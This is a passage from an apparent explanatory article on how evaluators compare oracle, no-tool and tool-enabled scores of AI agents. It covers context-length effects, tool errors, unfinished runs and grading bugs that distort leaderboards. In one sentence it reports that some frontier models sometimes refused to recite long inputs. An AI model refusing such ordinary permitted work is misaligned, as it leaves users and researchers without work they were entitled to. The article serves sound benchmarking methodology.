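Zhang and colleagues' clean-evidence scores come from the one version of each question, out of five, that had no distractors. Comparing these scores with those from their ordinary tool runs measures only the effect of the distractors, which lowered Qwen3-4B's score on HotpotQA by 2.1 points. To measure the effect of the tools, an evaluator has to compare runs with and without them on the same clean text.

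| Model | HotpotQA, no tools | HotpotQA, tools | GSM8K, no tools | GSM8K, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 74.5% | 91.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.8% | 84.6% | 94.0% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 87.1% | 93.2% | 75.4% |

On HotpotQA, turning the tools on changed each score by about a point. If the same models scored much lower when they had to search for the evidence, the evaluator could attribute nearly all of that gap to the search rather than the tool format. However, the agents made barely more than one call per question. An agent that searches 20 times also has to handle a long context full of results, and giving it the evidence at the start makes most of those searches unnecessary. The fourth cell can therefore understate how much using tools lowers scores in a real search.

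In the GSM8K results, all three models lost more from using tools on clean problems than on problems with distractors (39.8 against 31.8 points for Qwen3-4B). The loss was smaller with distractors because they lowered the scores without tools more than the scores with them. Distractors therefore can't be the cause of the loss here, although Zhang and colleagues present it as something that happens when distractors are present.

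### A tool that returns the gold answer

The "oracle calculator" condition, in which tools always return the correct final answer, raised Qwen3-4B's score from 72.3% to 93.1% on HotpotQA and from 52.1% to 89.2% on GSM8K. Clean evidence added only 2.1 points on HotpotQA and 0.4 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computation and tool interaction limit these agents more than evidence quality does.

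The comparison is uneven because clean evidence removes one difficulty, while the gold answer removes all of them. A model that misread the question, chose the wrong sentence or planned the wrong calculation can still copy the answer. On HotpotQA, the tool also supplied the exact wording that Qwen3-4B needed under exact match. The 20.7-point gain therefore includes fixes to errors of every kind, and no part of it can be attributed specifically to computation.

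An oracle calculator can also lead a model that reasons correctly to a wrong answer. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. It might first use the calculator for 48 ÷ 2. A real calculator returns 24, and the model adds 48 to get 72. The oracle calculator instead returns 72, the final answer. If the model treats that as the May sales and adds 48, it answers 120.

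GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% on GSM8K with the oracle calculator, compared with 90.7% without tools. Its lowest score, 76.4%, came on the version padded with paraphrases, where it made 2.15 calls per problem. On the other versions it made about 1.2 calls per problem and scored between 82.6% and 85.4%. A model that calculates in several steps has more chances to mistake the final answer for an intermediate one.

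This probe tests how an agent handles an answer it has been given. It doesn't belong in a breakdown of the gap between oracle and tool-enabled scores, because the agent isn't given the answer in either setting.

### Partial oracles in EarthVerse

In EarthVerse, Cui and colleagues started every comparison from the same tool-using agent and gave it one kind of help at a time. The agent was GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, with software that selected 20 relevant tools for each task. The main score is the average of an answer score and a process score. For the process score, a judge model grades how the agent chose its sources, calculated and reasoned.

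| Help given | Main score | Change | 95% interval for the change | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.39 | | | 66.90 |
| Names of the relevant files | 81.11 | +14.72 | +5.48 to +24.69 | 79.46 |
| Evidence map | 77.73 | +11.34 | +2.34 to +21.25 | 76.96 |
| Useful classes of tool | 68.58 | +2.19 | −3.55 to +7.28 | 68.53 |
| Short plan | 65.84 | −0.54 | −7.07 to +4.35 | 65.19 |

Only the two kinds of help with evidence have intervals that exclude zero, which is good reason to think that working out which files matter was a major difficulty for this agent. The agent opened 11.3 files per task on average both with and without the list, so the list must have led it to better files, not more of them.

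The main score somewhat overstates the benefit because the process score rewards choosing the right sources, and an agent that has been given their names gets much of that credit automatically. The process score rose by 16.9 points. The answer score rose by 12.6 points, which is the figure to use when judging whether better access to evidence produces better answers.

The evidence map reveals more than the list of files, yet the agent scored lower with it. The difference could be due to chance, since the intervals overlap widely. The longer prompt could also have lowered the score. Runs with the map used about 295,000 tokens, compared with 188,000 with the list, even though the agent made fewer tool calls. Cui and colleagues suggest that the agent has to decide whether to trust the summary or reopen the source behind it.

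The intervals are wide because the study used a small set of tasks. The average numbers of tool calls and files are all multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 20 tasks. With so few, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. Removing one supporting file from the package changed the score by −2.0 points, with an interval from −12.1 to +7.1, which doesn't show that agents can do without the file.

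These gains don't add up to the gap between the unaided agent's score and a perfect one. The list and the map overlap, and each form of help was tested while the other obstacles were still in place. A plan may help a lot, but only if the agent can find the right files. Testing this would take one more condition, in which the agent gets both the list and the plan.

### One agent's evidence, another agent's answer

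Oracle evidence is cleaner than anything an agent collects, so a high oracle score doesn't show how well an agent uses its own search results. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, tested this more directly with SeekBench, a benchmark for the search process. They gave one agent's finished searches to another agent, which wrote the answer without searching again. The six agents were all versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model. Base was the model itself, another had examples in its prompt, and the other four had been trained to search with reinforcement learning.

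Search-R1 was the best at answering from evidence that other agents had collected. On average, its answers scored 1.27 F1 points higher than those agents' own answers. The other three trained agents gained between 0.33 and 0.99 points.

Shao and colleagues ran the exchange in both directions for some pairs of agents. Adding the reported gains to the agents' overall scores gives a small grid of scores for Search-R1 and another trained agent, ReSearch.

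| F1 | Search-R1 answers | ReSearch answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from Search-R1 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Evidence from ReSearch | 40.0 | 38.3 |

Search-R1 beat ReSearch by a point when each worked alone. The grid suggests that this lead came from answering, because Search-R1 scored higher than ReSearch with either set of evidence. It doesn't show which agent collected better evidence, since each did better with the other's evidence than with its own. These differences are under two points and could be noise, but they show why the evidence must be swapped in both directions. If only one agent had been tested with both sets, the other agent's evidence would have looked better.

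The largest gains came when the trained agents used evidence collected by Base. They scored 2.42 points higher than Base did with the same evidence. In their main text, Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy underestimates Base's reasoning, but in their appendix they suggest that Base collects good evidence and struggles to combine it. The set-up better supports the second interpretation, because agents other than Base did the reasoning.

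A large gain can reflect a low starting score rather than good evidence. Base started lowest, at 33.5, so it had the most room for improvement. Adding its gain of 2.42 gives 35.9, while the trained agents averaged about 39 with Search-R1's evidence and nearly 40 with that of ASearcher, the strongest agent overall. By this measure, Base's evidence was among the worst of the six, and Base was also weak at using evidence.

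The answering agent received the other agent's reasoning along with its search results, and it also made a fresh attempt at the question. Either the reasoning or the fresh attempt could raise the score without any better use of evidence. Two easy additions to the design would measure these effects. Having each agent answer again from its own finished search would show the effect of a second attempt, and removing the reasoning from the record would show how much the evidence contributes by itself.

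### What the extra runs cost

| Design | Extra runs | What it can separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence with tools on | One setting | The cost of tools from the lack of evidence | Runs are shorter than real searches |
| Chain with dummy tools | Two settings | The prompt, the calls and the results | Empty results can mislead |
| Partial oracles | One setting for each kind of help | One obstacle from the others | Effects overlap and don't add up |
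| Exchanged evidence | One answer per question for each pairing, with no new searches | Collecting evidence from using it | The reader also sees the first agent's reasoning |
| Every combination of $k$ components | $2^k$ settings in total | Average contributions that don't depend on order | Each new component doubles the cost |

For an evaluator who already has oracle and tool-enabled scores, the fourth cell adds the most information for the least money, because the evidence is already in the prompt and the agent has little reason to search for long. Exchanging evidence between agents is also cheap once the trajectories exist, but the number of pairings grows quickly. Six agents can form 30 ordered pairings, of which Shao and colleagues ran 20.

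Partial oracles cost far more, since the agent runs a full investigation each time. Cui and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5.5 on all 405 EarthVerse tasks at $2,732. At the same price per token, their four oracles would cost about $540 on 20 tasks and about $10,900 on the full set. Halving the width of the intervals from the 20-task run would take roughly 80 tasks and cost about $2,200.

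## How the length of the context distorts the comparisons

None of these designs holds context length constant. A no-tool prompt is usually a few sentences long. Gold evidence can add anything from seven short facts to several long web pages, and a tool-enabled run accumulates search results unless the harness removes them.

Extra text can lower a score in four ways. The added length alone can hurt performance, even if the text is blank. The text can distract the model, especially if it resembles the evidence. It can push the evidence into a part of the context that the model uses poorly. It can also overflow the context window, the most text that a model can process at once.

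Oracle and tool-enabled contexts are both longer than no-tool ones, so these effects make evidence and tools look less useful than they would be in a short context. When the oracle and tool-enabled settings are compared with each other, the bias can favor either one, because either can have the longer context.

### Padding with perfect retrieval

Researchers had often attributed models' poor results on long prompts to a failure to find the relevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still did worse when they could find it. They split short problems into evidence followed by a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the two. The problems came from GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and a new task of adding up three of 50 listed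 variables.

In separate runs, two small open models had to recite the evidence and question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, but its accuracy at answering them fell from 63% to 39% when the padding was added.

Du and colleagues then made the padding less distracting. They replaced the essays with spaces, and in another version they masked the padding so the model couldn't attend to it. With masking, the model can read the same text as in the short prompt, but the question is 30,000 positions further from the evidence. They also tried putting the spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

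| Task | Score without padding | Essays | Spaces | Masked padding | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | about 96% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | about 87% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | about 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| HumanEval | about 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

On the variables task, padding with essays lowered the score by 37 points more than padding with spaces, so the content of the padding mattered. Keeping the evidence next to the question cut the loss from 48 points to 20, so distance mattered too. On MMLU, the loss was about 20 points whatever the padding contained and wherever it went, which is the clearest sign that length alone has an effect. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between columns mean little.

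"Perfect retrieval" is slightly overstated, because Llama's recitation score on the variables task also fell, by 17 points. More importantly, a model that can copy the evidence when told to may still overlook it when asked only for the answer. The masked runs are less open to this objection because the model had nothing else to attend to.

Du and colleagues summarise their results across five models as declines of 13.9% to 85%. Both figures are percentage-point losses by the small open models. Mistral 7B lost 13.9 points on MMLU with 7,500 tokens of essays as padding, and Llama lost 85 points on the variables task with 30,000. The other three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, received spaces as padding and mostly lost between 0 and 11 points, though Gemini gained 6 to 9 points on GSM8K. Du and colleagues didn't test recitation in these three models because they sometimes refused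 to recite long inputs.

Claude's MMLU score was the exception, falling from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, and a loss of reasoning ability alone wouldn't push the score that far below chance, so Claude probably stopped answering in the required form.

The proposed remedy has the model recite the relevant text, then answer from a new prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added 5.6 points without padding, so shortening the prompt may not explain the whole gain. On two sets of document questions from RULER, a long-context benchmark, GPT-4o gained up to 4 points. The method depends on accurate recitation, and it made the small open models worse on RULER because they often failed to retrieve the right text.

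### Shorter reasoning in newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy in long contexts, though by very different amounts. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before olympiad maths problems and questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark.

| Model | Olympiad maths, alone | With Shakespeare | GPQA-Diamond, alone | With Shakespeare |
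|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

All five models also reasoned for less time. On the maths problems, Gemini used 14% fewer reasoning tokens and gpt-oss used 51% fewer. Most of the reduction came after the model had reached its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work.

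To test whether the context itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens, although the reasoning so far was identical. Asking models for maximum effort didn't prevent the shortening.

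Text from Shakespeare is easy to recognise as irrelevant, and these models weren't searching, so search results may not have the same effect. If they do, an agent will check its candidate answers less carefully as its context grows, and an evaluator could mistake this for a weakness in evidence synthesis.

Harder questions often need more evidence, which makes length easy to confuse with difficulty. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) compared logic problems that need different numbers of deductive steps. In a regression on the original problems, length accounted for most of the errors, and the number of steps had no significant effect. When the researchers fixed the length for each problem, both factors lowered accuracy by comparable amounts. Even at a proof depth of zero, accuracy fell from 99.1% with a median of 133 tokens to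 85.5% with 2,604.

The kind of padding matters too. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) added four kinds of padding before or after the material and concluded that length isn't a bottleneck for every model. Some models' scores depended on what the padding contained, and fell most with English text.

The position of the evidence can matter as much as the length of the context. In Xia's tests with 32,000-token contexts, three small models gained most from evidence in the last tenth of the context and little from evidence in the early or middle parts. So an agent that finds the key document early and keeps searching moves that document into a worse position. Supplying the evidence in compact form restored nearly all of the possible gain for the Qwen models but not for Gemma3-12B.

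### When the oracle prompt is longer

Oracle prompts aren't always short. In BrowseComp-Plus, Chen, Ma and colleagues report an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question and 5,179 words per document. An average oracle prompt would contain about 31,600 words, or roughly 41,000 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. This is an estimate because the word count is an average over the whole library, and the supporting documents may be longer or shorter than the rest.

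Each search returns at most five extracts of 512 tokens, or 2,560 tokens in total. Multiplying that by the average number of searches gives the most text that search results could add to the context on average.

| Model | Searches per question | Tokens of search results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | up to 2,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 to 10.4 | up to 22,000 to 26,000 |
| GPT-5 | 21.7 to 23.2 | up to 56,000 to 59,000 |

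The lower figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the embedding retriever and the higher ones from BM25. None of these figures includes the model's own reasoning or queries.

The oracle setting therefore gave GPT-4.1 more text than its searches did. If length hurt its performance, it lowered the oracle score more, and the gap between the two settings understates how much the score drops when the model has to search. For GPT-5, the search context would be longer, so the same effect would make the gap overstate that drop.

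When GPT-4.1 had a tool for opening whole documents, its context happened to be about as long as in the oracle setting. It made 10 searches and opened 1.85 documents per question, for a total of about 38,000 tokens, but still scored 50 points below its oracle score. Length alone can't explain much of that gap. The other possible causes are missing evidence, distracting text and the use of tools.

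For Qwen3-32B, the oracle prompt was about 17 times as long as its search results, and 50 of its oracle errors came from context overflow. Leaving out those 50 questions would raise its oracle score from 83.3% to 88.6%. But questions with very long documents may also be unusual in other ways, so reporting both scores is better than replacing one with the other.

### All the data in one prompt

HERB, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, shows how differently models cope with extra text. It simulates a software company with 30 products and 39,190 messages, documents and other records. The oracle prompt contains 0.213% of the data. The long-context prompt contains everything about the relevant product, which is 3.33% of the data, or about 16 times as much. Agents searched either that product's data or the whole company's. Scores are averages across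 four types of question, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Oracle | Long context | Agent, one product | Agent, whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 76.6 | 41.9 | 25.4 |
| o4-mini | 80.0 | 57.8 | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.3 | 50.3 | 40.3 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 58.7 | 34.8 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.1 | 18.2 | 35.3 | 25.3 |

Gemini scored 9 points lower with the long prompt than with the oracle prompt, and Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, scored 52 points lower. Both prompts contained the evidence, so these drops come from the combined effect of length, distraction and position.

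The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion about search. Gemini scored 35 points higher with the product's data in its prompt than when it had to search the same data, so search looks like its main problem. Llama 3.1 scored 17 points lower with all the data in its prompt than when it had to search, so search appears to help it. The two models differ much less when the agent setting is compared with the oracle setting, since both scored about 35 to 44 points lower as agents.

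The agent scores don't measure search alone either. If a judge model rated an agent's answer unsatisfactory, the harness fell back on an ordinary retriever. The harness also limited each run to 20 tool calls because of the 131,000-token context limit, so context length restricted how much an agent could search.

### Tools that return text the model already has

A search tool can help even when the evidence is already in the prompt. In *Agentic Context Strategies for Multi-Format Document Understanding*, Uniyal, Singh and Nadel (2026) tested six models on company filings, tables and slides, with 50 questions for each combination of model, format and method. The filings averaged about 15,000 tokens and the prompt had room for 28,000, so most filings fitted in full.

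On the filings, adding tools for searching and rereading the document raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 20% to 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 18% to 30%, while GPT-5 stayed at 18%. Uniyal and colleagues argue that tools give access to information outside the context, but each filing was already in the prompt. The tools more likely helped by copying the relevant section to the end of the context, much as recitation does. The extra turns may also have helped by giving the models more time to reason.

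The headline result, a rise from 6% to 46% when a model with retrieved passages also gets tools, compares GPT-5 without tools to Sonnet with them. When the model was held fixed, adding tools raised GPT-5's score from 6% to 16% and Sonnet's from 2% to 46%.

The paper also reports that tools made models abstain less but commit more confident errors. In one comparison, abstentions fell from 24% to 14% and accuracy rose from 22% to 40%. The remaining answers, which must be wrong, fell from 54% to 46%, or from 27 to 23 of the 50 questions, so the number of confident errors didn't rise.

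The claim is based instead on a breakdown of 100 errors. Calculation errors made up 12% of errors without tools and 34% with them, while the share caused by missing context fell from 62% to 18%. When one kind of error becomes rarer, the others make up a larger share even if their number doesn't change. Applying the shares to Sonnet's scores suggests that calculation errors rose from about 12% of all questions to 18%, but the sample may have included errors by other models. A model that finds more of the numbers will attempt more calculations and get some wrong.

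### What the harness removes

The harness can change the length of the context during a run. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 entered hotel receipts into accounting software, where each tool call returned a long description of the current form. The agent completed 71.0% of the tasks with its full history, 79.0% when the harness kept only the last five tool calls, and 91.6% when the harness also kept a short summary of recently deleted calls. The version with the summary used 63% fewer tokens than the one with the full history.

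Judging by the errors, outdated text probably did more harm than length. With the full history, the agent relied on an old version of the form in 34 failures, compared with 6 after the harness deleted older calls. But deletion raised the number of runs in which the agent stopped too early from 9 to 18, and the summary cut this to 3.

This result may not carry over to question answering. An old form is wrong once the agent has changed it, but a document found on the first search stays accurate and may be needed for the final answer. Deleting early results could therefore remove gold evidence. Either way, a rule in the harness can raise or lower the score of the same model with the same tools by many points, so evaluators should publish that rule with the score.

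### Separating length from the rest

Evaluators can add runs between the oracle and tool-enabled settings to estimate these effects. Suppose an agent scores 90 with gold evidence and 57 with live search, and the evaluator has saved the agent's search results.

| Run | Score | Change | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence alone | 90 | | |
| Gold evidence with neutral padding | 87 | −3 | Length |
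| Gold evidence among the saved results | 79 | −8 | Distracting text |
| Saved results alone, no tools | 61 | −18 | Missing evidence |
| Live search | 57 | −4 | Running the tools |

The padded prompt should be as long as the one with saved results, and the gold evidence should be in the same place in both. Otherwise, the 8-point loss would include effects of length and position. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) likewise adds irrelevant text while holding the evidence and the difficulty constant. But no padding is entirely neutral, since models respond differently to spaces, essays and foreign text. If the oracle prompt is already the longer one, as it was for GPT-4.1, the evaluator can pad the saved results instead.

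Real distractors are better than random text for estimating how much search results mislead a model. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) measures the effects of random and misleading text separately by testing each problem with no added text, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a misleading text written for that problem. BrowseComp-Plus has about 76 distracting documents per question, and showing 512 tokens of each would add about 39,000 tokens, a realistic length for a search run. However, an agent's own queries may retrieve documents that are more or less tempting than these.

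Replaying saved results without tools removes the tool descriptions, the calls and the decision about when to stop. The 4-point change in the last row combines the effects of these removals with the effect of a fresh attempt at the question. Including the agent's reasoning, as Shao and colleagues did, mixes its conclusions with the evidence, but omitting the reasoning removes useful intermediate steps. The saved results still reflect the original agent's memory, which it used to write its queries.

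Evaluators should at least report token counts, and say which count they mean. Consider an agent that makes 22 searches, each adding 2,560 tokens. Its final context contains about 56,000 tokens of results. But the model reads the earlier results again after every search, so the total it processes is

$$2{,}560 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 22) = 2{,}560 \times 253 \approx 648{,}000.$$

The total length matters for cost, but the final length is the one to compare with an oracle prompt. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* reports each agent's median and mean context length alongside its share of unfinished runs. Such figures can show that context length differs between settings, but they can't show that length caused the errors, because agents also search longest on the questions they find hardest.

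## How tool errors, budgets and unfinished runs are counted

Long runs also have more chances to break before they produce an answer. A no-tool or oracle run usually needs one request to the model. An agent that searches 20 times needs about 20 requests to the model and 20 to the search engine, and a failure in any of them can end the run. If each request has a 0.2% chance of failing for good, a run with one request fails 0.2% of the time, and a run with 40 fails

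$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{40} = 7.7\%$$

of the time. If the evaluator scores failed runs as wrong, nearly all of this loss falls on the tool-enabled setting. Tools then seem to add less than they do, and having to search seems to cost more.

Oracle and no-tool runs also fail, though less often. Oracle prompts can overflow the context window, as they did for Qwen3-32B on BrowseComp-Plus, and no-tool runs can hit an output limit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that properly testing gpt-oss-120B on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond takes more than 32,000 tokens. Some companies that serve the model allow fewer.

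### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Example | Part of the capability under test? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call or answer | The model leaves out a required argument | Yes, if the instructions made the format clear |
| Error that the tool reports back | The agent asks for a page that no longer exists | The agent's response is, but the error usually isn't |
| Harness crash or rate limit | The provider rejects requests because the evaluator sent too many | No |
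| Exhausted budget | The run reaches its limit on turns, tokens, time or money | Yes, if the evaluator set the limit in advance and slow servers didn't use it up |

A model that can't write a valid query can't search, so malformed calls should count against its score. But they can hide the difference the evaluator wants to measure. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated office work such as refunds, not on question answering. In one experiment, the agent had to decide whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. It either received the relevant records in its prompt, much as in an oracle setting, or had to retrieve them. Invalid outputs counted as wrong. The table shows two models in the same harness, with 99 scenarios per condition. The last two rows leave out the invalid outputs.

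| | Claude Opus 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid outputs, records supplied | 5 | 23 |
| Invalid outputs, records retrieved | 24 | 1 |
| Accuracy, records supplied | 94.9% | 73.7% |
| Accuracy, records retrieved | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy of valid outputs, records supplied | 100% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy of valid outputs, records retrieved | 96.0% | 84.7% |

Claude scores 22 points lower when it has to retrieve the records, but only 4 points lower among valid outputs. GLM seems to score 10 points higher when it has to retrieve them, but among valid outputs it scores 11 points lower. The valid outputs may come from easier scenarios, so these figures aren't corrected scores. Still, Claude lost only 5 points in Claude Code, its maker's harness, so formatting probably explains most of the 22-point drop.

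Errors that a tool reports back need more care. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool failure as a broken component that can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to its capability. Its grading scale, applied mostly to coding, research and customer-service tasks, distinguishes a clear fault with no apparent effect from one that changes whether the agent passes. For a search agent, a dead link is an ordinary obstacle that a good agent handles by opening another page, but no agent can recover if the search service is down for the whole run.

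*Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, attributes 36.3% of completely wrong runs to "retrieval/tooling failures". This category combines bad searches with broken tools, so the figure doesn't show how many of the errors a more reliable tool would prevent.

Runs also exhaust their budgets for different reasons. In *Proof of Time*, loops of repeated searches and debugging were the largest cause of incomplete runs, and an agent stuck in such a loop is failing at the task. A slow server can use up the same time limit even when the agent has made no mistake. A timeout can also hide another error, so the labelling guide in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) calls for labelling both the timeout and the error when a run times out and its partial answer is already wrong.

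### Answering from memory after a failed search

An agent whose search fails can still answer from memory. The harness then records a finished tool-enabled run, although the agent had no more evidence than in the no-tool setting. Suppose an agent scores 70% when search works and 25% with no tools. If search is down in a random fifth of its runs, and it recalls answers as well as it does with no tools, it scores

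$$0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 25 = 61\%.$$

The measured gain from tools falls from 45 points to 36. The real fall could be larger, because the models in *LiveBrowseComp*'s evidence-blocked runs lost most of the answers they could give without tools.

For a company choosing a product, falling back on memory is useful behaviour, and these runs belong in the score if outages are as common in real use. For a study of search, they blend two settings. The evaluator should rerun them, but the decision to rerun has to depend on the error in the log, never on the answer. If the evaluator reran only the affected runs that ended in a wrong answer, the agent would keep its 25% from memory and get another chance at the rest. Treating the attempts as independent, it would score

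$$25 + 0.75 \times 70 = 77.5\%$$

on those questions, which is better than it does when search never fails.

### Scoring 40 unfinished runs

Suppose an agent attempts 500 questions with tools. It answers 299 correctly and 161 wrongly, and the other 40 runs end without a scorable answer. The score is 59.8% (299/500) if the evaluator counts those 40 runs as wrong, and 65.0% (299/460) if the evaluator drops them.

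Neither figure is necessarily what the agent would have scored if every run had finished. With $N$ questions, $C$ right answers and $U$ unfinished runs, that score $S$ must satisfy

$$\frac{C}{N} \le S \le \frac{C+U}{N}.$$

Here the bounds are 59.8% and 67.8%. They cover only the missing answers and take no account of chance variation between runs.

Dropping the 40 unfinished runs amounts to assuming that the agent would have answered 26 of them correctly, the same rate as in the finished runs. This is usually too generous, because hard questions lead to longer runs, which are more likely to hit a limit. If the agent would have got only 8 of the 40 right, its score would be 61.4%, and dropping them overstates it by 3.6 points.

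Random crashes cause the same bias. At the 0.2% failure rate above, a run of 10 requests fails 2% of the time and a run of 100 fails 18% of the time. The failures are unrelated to the content of the questions, but they still remove more of the hard ones.

The best evidence of this from question answering is Tongyi DeepResearch's result on BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions that overflowed its context were also harder for other agents. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), whose agents produce files instead of short answers, reports a similar pattern. Its five-hour limit cut off 3.1% of runs on the easiest tier of tasks and 6.4% on the hardest. The harness scored whatever files existed at that point, and these runs averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others. Being cut off must explain part of the low score. Because only 3.8% of all runs reached the limit, dropping them would raise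 the average by half a point.

Whether an unfinished run's outcome is unknown depends on why the run didn't finish. Suppose 28 of the 40 runs exhausted their budget and 12 crashed because of the harness. If the evaluator wants the score under that budget, the 28 count as wrong. Only the outcomes of the 12 crashed runs are missing, which narrows the bounds to 59.8% and 62.2%, and rerunning those 12 would settle the score.

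Bounds on a score also give bounds on the difference between settings. If the agent answers 150 questions correctly without tools and finishes every run, its no-tool score is 30.0%, and the gain from tools is between 29.8 and 32.2 points. Dropping all 40 unfinished runs would give a gain of 35.0 points, which is outside those bounds, and would compare scores on two different sets of questions.

### Failures that the code hides

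Readers often can't work out these bounds because evaluation software rarely reports the counts. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular code repositories for running evaluations or training models. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the score. The code dropped failures without a visible count in 31 repositories, absorbed them into the score in 11, and logged them elsewhere in 9. One repository appears in two groups because its tests handle failures in different ways. Masters and colleagues selected the repositories by category and included coding, web tasks and training as well as question answering, so the counts don't estimate how common each practice is in general.

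OpenAI's code for SimpleQA counts a question as "not attempted" if it can't read the judge model's verdict. The reported score that Masters and colleagues examined is the number of right answers divided by the number of attempted questions, so it leaves out these failures along with the questions that the model declined.

Measuring accuracy only on attempted questions can hide most of the gain from tools. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model without tools gets 30 right, 10 wrong and declines 60. With tools, it gets 70 right, 20 wrong and declines 10. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises only from 75% to 78%, although it answers 40 more questions correctly.

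Masters and colleagues compared two coding agents built on the same version of GPT-4o. One had submitted nothing for 50 of 500 tasks, and the other for 4. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points when missing submissions were counted as failures and 13.3 points when they were excluded.

A harness can also record an agent's failure to respond as a decision. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), language models ran the four companies in a simulated supply chain. When a request to the model failed, the software ordered zero units for that company and logged a rule violation. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 decisions and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's. After Amar separated failed requests from decisions and reran the games, each model had one real violation.

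Luna and DeepSeek failed for different reasons. Luna had exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and its rate-limit failures stopped once the software respected the limit. DeepSeek's output had been cut off at 4,000 tokens. With the cap raised to 12,000, it still failed seven times, each time using every token on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. Waiting longer between requests would fix Luna's problem but perhaps not DeepSeek's, so a single count of "API errors" would be misleading. Amar recommends reporting cases where "the agent never decided" as a separate number. In question answering, the equivalent mistake is to record an empty response as a wrong answer or as a choice not to answer.

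Sometimes an agent finishes a task but is marked as failing because the grader never runs. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined an airline customer-service benchmark on a public leaderboard. Its software graded only conversations that ended in certain ways. One agent, Generalist, often ended them differently, so the software graded only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% of a rival agent's, and counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations under the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which turned a 13-point gap into a tie.

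Part of that rise was easy to achieve, because on many tasks an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning, but did not change the published scores.

### Infrastructure noise

The most detailed measurements of infrastructure failures come from Terminal-Bench, a set of programming and other computer tasks that agents carry out on a command line. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves runs that ended in an infrastructure error, such as a provider interruption or a crashed container, out of its breakdown of agents' failures. These made up about 27% of all runs. Leaving them out avoids blaming agents for them, but if some agents or tasks had more of these errors than others, the remaining runs would not be a fair sample.

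Timed-out runs stayed in the analysis, and the harness graded whatever work the agent had left. Of them, 11.8% passed, so an automatic zero would have counted those passing runs as failures. A search agent that runs out of time usually leaves no file to grade, so the nearest equivalent is to make it answer from what it has found so far.

Anthropic's February 2026 post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a more controlled test, which ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings. The settings ranged from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processing power to no cap.

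| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strict setting |
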